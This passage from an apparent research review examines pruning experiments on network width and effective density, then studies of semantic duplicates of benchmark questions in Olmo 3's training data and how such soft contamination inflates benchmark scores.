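The first explanation is that weights that start small stay small and unimportant. The share of small initial weights is the same at every width, so this would keep the density stable. Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training, expecting a 16% overlap by chance (0.4 × 0.4). In the first layer of the fully connected network, the overlap was 7.2% at default width and 3.1% at the largest width, which they found surprising. With Adam, the overlap was 58% to 60% in the two convolutional layers and above 16% in all the others. They concluded that the initial weights may play a role in the convolutional network but do not explain the result for the fully connected one.

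The chance level seems wrong. Two sets that each contain 40% of the weights can't share more than 40% of all the weights, so an overlap of 58% must be a share of something smaller than the whole network. If it is a share of the 40% set, chance is 40%. The convolutional layers would still be well above chance, but the first dense layer would be at or slightly above it (40% to 48%), and the last two layers would be below it.

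They also found that He initialization gives somewhat higher densities than Glorot, and took the small difference as a sign that initialization is not the cause. But both schemes draw weights uniformly from a range around zero and differ only in its width. The proportion of relatively small weights is the same in both, so this comparison can't test the explanation.

Another possibility is that wide networks learn different functions, which take more weights to implement. To test this, the researchers recorded which validation images each network classified correctly, and plotted networks with similar records close together. The widest fully connected networks clustered together, while the narrowest were very dissimilar. All of them were over 90% accurate, so their records could differ on relatively few images. The convolutional networks showed no clear pattern. As Schoots and colleagues point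 out, this test cannot show whether the functions differ on data outside the training distribution.

Finally, wide networks might use their extra room for more specialised units, each of which responds to a single feature. The evidence comes from an earlier study by J. H. Park of networks with one hidden layer, where doubling the width made units more selective for particular classes with Adam and Adagrad but had mixed effects with SGD. The fully connected networks here were trained with SGD, and the authors leave this explanation open.

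A simpler explanation may be that nothing in the training encouraged networks to leave weights unused. All the weights started at random values, and the researchers did not use weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the overall size of the weights amounts to a strong preference for simple programs. Repeating the pruning experiment with weight decay would show whether the core still grows as fast.

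### From density to generalization

The experiments cover small image classifiers. The pruning rule is crude because it removes the smallest weights, and as the authors acknowledge, a small weight can be crucial and a large one useless. The rule also removes the same share of weights from every layer, so damage to one fragile layer can stop the pruning while other layers could still lose many more. In the convolutional network, the first dense layer holds nearly all the weights, but damage to the much smaller convolutional layers might determine the density of the whole network.

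Schoots and colleagues did not test any of the networks on shifted data. A dense network might have memorised more of its training set, or it might compute the same simple function with many redundant weights. Any link between effective density and generalization is therefore a conjecture.

They suggest that singular learning theory could supply a better measure of a network's true size. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) test such a measure, the local learning coefficient λ, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Near a trained network's weights, the settings that raise the loss by at most ε fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. In a network of d weights with no redundancy, λ is d/2. It is lower if the weights can change in some directions without affecting the result, including directions that change many weights at once, which pruning one weight at a time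 would miss.

The theory predicts that a network with a higher λ needs its weights stored more precisely. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights increasingly coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Some of this agreement arises because both quantities increase during training. They also tried removing attention heads, which are larger components than single weights, but the resulting curves were too rugged to compare with λ. Their estimates of λ are sensitive to the estimation method's settings, some of which they changed with model size, so the results do not establish how a network's true size grows with its width.

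## Hidden copies of test questions in training data

The pruning experiments measured accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images. With small image sets, researchers can easily keep test and training images separate. This is much harder with language models, because developers train them on a large part of the public internet and test them on benchmarks, standard sets of questions that are often on the internet too. A benchmark score measures generalization only if the questions are new to the model.

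Developers know this, and delete training documents whose wording matches a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for the copies that remain, which share a question's content but not its wording. Schoots managed the project and led the design of the experiments, but the idea came from her co-author Gavin Leech. In *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, Leech asked what fraction of AI progress is "hidden interpolation", meaning that models answer test questions using similar items in ever larger training sets. He requested $47,000 on Manifund, a funding website, to cover computing and salaries. He raised nothing, but the team did the study anyway.

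### What counts as a copy

Leech's example is the question "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", which has the same answer as a request to name the artist behind La Gioconda. Spiesberger and colleagues found many such pairs in programming. Task 297 of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. One model's training data includes an exercise that asks for a function to turn a list such as [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The two solutions use different methods, but a model that has learned one exercise can do the other.

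Spiesberger and colleagues call such a training item a *semantic duplicate*, and its presence in the training data *soft contamination*. They use the term *shallow generalization* when training on duplicates also improves a model's results on the rest of the benchmark, but not on related benchmarks.

Many of their duplicates are less alike than the two list exercises. Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The method for the second task also solves the first, but only if the solver thinks to replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1.

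The researchers sorted 2,350 of their pairs by type. In 63.2% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 42.9% of those for MBPP, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same. Rewordings and translations, including near-verbatim ones, made up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. A teacher would normally say that a student who recognised a known algorithm in a new problem had generalized to some extent. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses an even wider definition of contamination, which includes discussions and fragments of solutions if they point towards an answer. Widening the definition makes it harder to distinguish contamination from ordinary learning.

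### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The search required a model with public training data, so the researchers chose Olmo 3. They searched a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all of the much smaller dataset from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Together, these contained about 350 million texts.

An embedding model turned each text and each test item into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

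similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each test item, the researchers took either the 100 closest texts or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check whether each text was a duplicate, and a stronger model to recheck the matches.

They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of CodeForces problems. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported 77.5% for CodeForces and found that a problem's difficulty had little effect on whether it had duplicates. The November version finds that easier problems are more likely to have them.

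The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data. They also checked 190 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that most of its errors were missed duplicates. But an item counts if even one of its 100 candidates is judged a duplicate, so a low rate of false matches can greatly inflate the total. In the check on MBPP, the judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. If such errors were independent, 99% of items would have at least one false duplicate. The MBPP result does not depend on these errors, because the single closest text was a duplicate for 90% of items.

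For CodeForces, the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, so the 76% figure relies heavily on the other candidates. The judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of 1%, which would give 63% of problems a false match. The second model probably removed many false matches, but the 76% figure is still less reliable than the one for MBPP.

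A duplicate question can also come with a wrong answer. In one CodeForces problem, the solver must find how many cakes Alice can eat if Bob tries to keep that number low. Olmo's training data contains almost the same problem, but in the program given as its solution, Bob picks the moves that are best for Alice.

### Why filters miss them

The usual filters look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. Earlier work had found that these filters miss many semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the documentation of nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares wording. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a filter for meaning, and it gives no details.

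This had not changed much by November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searches for shared runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that this will not find paraphrased or translated test items. It reports matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any of its datasets, but this figure counts only copies the filter can detect.

Even exact copies can remain in training data. Olmo 3's developers reported its score on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, but at least 49.5% of those puzzles were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of the model's training. For the larger puzzles, the share was 70% or more. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase.

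Soft contamination may not be visible in a model's scores during training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's training data contained machine-made paraphrases of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but it did not jump when the paraphrases were introduced, and scores on some other benchmarks rose by similar or larger amounts. The score curve alone therefore cannot distinguish real improvement from inflation caused by the paraphrases.

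### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues created duplicates of half of a benchmark and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. They then tested it on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark meant to require similar skills. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the step-by-step solutions that Olmo trained on.

The main benchmark was MuSR, which contains murder mysteries generated from trees of facts. The model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. The researchers produced duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, from a version with one irrelevant branch changed, or from a version with every branch about the innocent suspect changed. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote different Python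 solutions.

The table shows accuracy in percent. For models that trained on neither half, both columns show the score on the whole benchmark. "Similar texts" are items from Olmo's own training data with high cosine similarity to the test items. Ranges cover several types of duplicate or several sources of similar texts.

| Benchmark (control) | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
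| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing extra | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts | 65.3–68.6 | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | Nothing extra | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar texts | 22.9 | 22.9 | – |
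| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing extra | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | 48.8 | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Only MuSR shows the full pattern of shallow generalization. Accuracy rises by about 20 points on both halves, while the control stays flat. But Olmo's score on the control, a set of detective puzzles, is close to chance. If those puzzles are far too hard for the model, a moderate improvement in its reasoning might not raise its score.

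The model improved equally on both halves, even though it had trained on duplicates of only the seen mysteries, so duplication may not matter here. The model may instead have learned how to solve this kind of mystery by practicing with good worked solutions. When a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions, accuracy reached only 81% to 83%. Spiesberger and colleagues mention a related phenomenon, which Domínguez-Olmedo and colleagues called "training on the test task" in 2024. That phrase seems to describe the MuSR result better than "contamination" does.

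The researchers argue that topical similarity can't explain the gains, because training on similar texts did not help. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because the closest texts in Olmo's data had a similarity of only about 0.4. The researchers found no problems like MuSR's among them, so those texts gave the model no practice with murder mysteries. A stronger test would compare training on duplicates with training on the same number of new mysteries from the same generator.

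On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped on both halves, but semantic duplicates hardly helped. The version that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from the originals. The control, ARC Challenge, consists of school science questions, so getting better at logic grids would not obviously improve a model's score on it.

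The MBPP results contradict the claim more directly. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half, but by nearly 12 points on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The researchers call the jump surprising and suggest that their varied, high-quality duplicates required some real generalization. Exact copies produced a large gain only on the seen half, as memorization would. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* also attributes the gains of small models pretrained on exact copies of the mathematics benchmark MATH to superficial memorization.

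### A realistic dose

The models in these experiments trained on little besides the duplicates. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues used the rate they had observed for MBPP. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. They mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into ordinary instruction data, replacing 500 of 10,000 examples. They trained a second model on clean data only and a third on data with exact copies.

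The next table shows accuracy on the unseen half after five and ten passes through the data. Before training, the three models scored between 50% and 55%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Passes | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 5 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| | 10 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| | 10 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
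| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| | 10 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After ten passes, the models with semantic duplicates in their training data beat the models without them by 10 to 11 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. The evidence in the February version was much weaker, and the researchers described it as mixed. Olmo scored 54.4% on the unseen half with duplicates and 50.0% on the whole benchmark without them, while Qwen3 scored slightly lower with duplicates (52.0%) than without them (53.6%). For the November version, the researchers ran each model 20 times per question and added Qwen3.5.

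Part of Olmo's gap comes from the clean model getting worse. Between the fifth and tenth pass, the contaminated model gained 5.9 points and the clean one lost 6.4. The contaminated model's advantage is only 5 points when measured against the clean model's score after five passes. The significance tests account for differences between questions, but not for variation between training runs, which the clean model's drop suggests could be several points. The two Qwen models provide better evidence because their clean versions improved with further training and still scored lower than the contaminated ones.

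The dose is probably too high to represent most benchmarks. MBPP consists of common beginners' exercises, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR and only a few for a typical CodeForces problem. Even for MBPP, the rate is uncertain. A rate of four in 10,000 would mean about 140,000 duplicates per item in the 350 million texts, but an appendix to the paper puts the number at tens to a hundred. The lower figure may include only the matches that the judge examined.

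As in the earlier experiment, the clean data contained no murder mysteries. The gains on unseen items show that a little practice with a type of problem can raise a benchmark score considerably, but not that the practice items have to duplicate test items.

### Whether one control benchmark is enough

The claim that generalization is shallow relies on a single control for each benchmark, so it matters whether different out-of-distribution tests tend to give similar results. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using a task in which a model decides how two sentences are logically related. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on one dataset and tested them on seven others throughout training.

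A model that improves on its own dataset often improves on others too, so instead of comparing raw scores, they measured how far each score was above or below the value predicted from the in-distribution score, as with effective robustness. They then calculated how strongly these differences correlated between pairs of tests.

They found no consistent pattern. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models did not show more agreement. The largest OPT model reached 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset but 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers only one kind of task, but it suggests that a flat score on TrueDetective is weak evidence about other related benchmarks. If Spiesberger and colleagues had used several controls for each benchmark, they might have found that either the jump on HumanEval or the flat scores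 were exceptional.

### How much of the progress is real

A search for responses to the contamination study found a citation in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the problem, but no replication or detailed critique. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a benchmark question in its original wording but solve a paraphrase, and concludes that memorization or contamination can't fully account for benchmark scores. This result is good evidence against memorized wording but weaker evidence against soft contamination, because a model that has trained on a paraphrase has no particular reason to do better on the original.

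The experiments also do not provide the fraction that Leech wanted. They estimate how much duplicates can add to a score, and the search establishes that duplicates exist, but neither measures how much duplicates have added to the scores that developers report. In December 2025, Leech put the fraction at 35% for gains on an index of benchmark results between 2023 and 2026. He gave this estimate in *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025), a Manifold prediction market on whether he will still believe at the end of 2026 that the fraction is above 25%. The market's probability has been as high as 43%, but only a handful of people had traded.

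Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, but state that they are not calling the gains illusory. They fine-tuned only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They expect the much larger training sets of frontier models to contain more duplicates, but nobody outside the companies can search that data. They also warn against treating Olmo as unusually contaminated, since they could find its duplicates only because its developers published the training data.

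One response to contamination is to replace the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer set of software tasks because the old one is increasingly contaminated. Leech doubts that new or private questions are safe if the tasks are short, because similar ones probably exist already. At least 3 of 15 questions in a 2025 mathematics competition had close variants online when the contestants took it.

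Open research problems avoid this difficulty, since no training set can contain a solution that nobody has found. Leech argued in his proposal that if models generalize less than people think, they should make less progress on unfamiliar tasks such as research. But in 2026, AI systems settled several long-open mathematical problems. In May, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model may have combined methods from its training data, as human mathematicians do, but it could not have copied the result. Such results show that the strongest systems can do much more than retrieve known answers, but not how much contamination has inflated their scores or those of the far smaller models in the study.

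Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that generalization to unfamiliar data may no longer be the goal. Developers could instead include every common task in the training data, and users with common tasks would have little reason to care how the model learned them. The researchers accept this position as valid, but say developers who take it should state openly that they have departed from the usual assumptions about training and testing. They also doubt that even perfect interpolation between known examples would be as useful in practice as real generalization. The difference may be small for familiar programming exercises, but it matters more when a user takes a high score as evidence that a model can handle a task unlike any in its training data.
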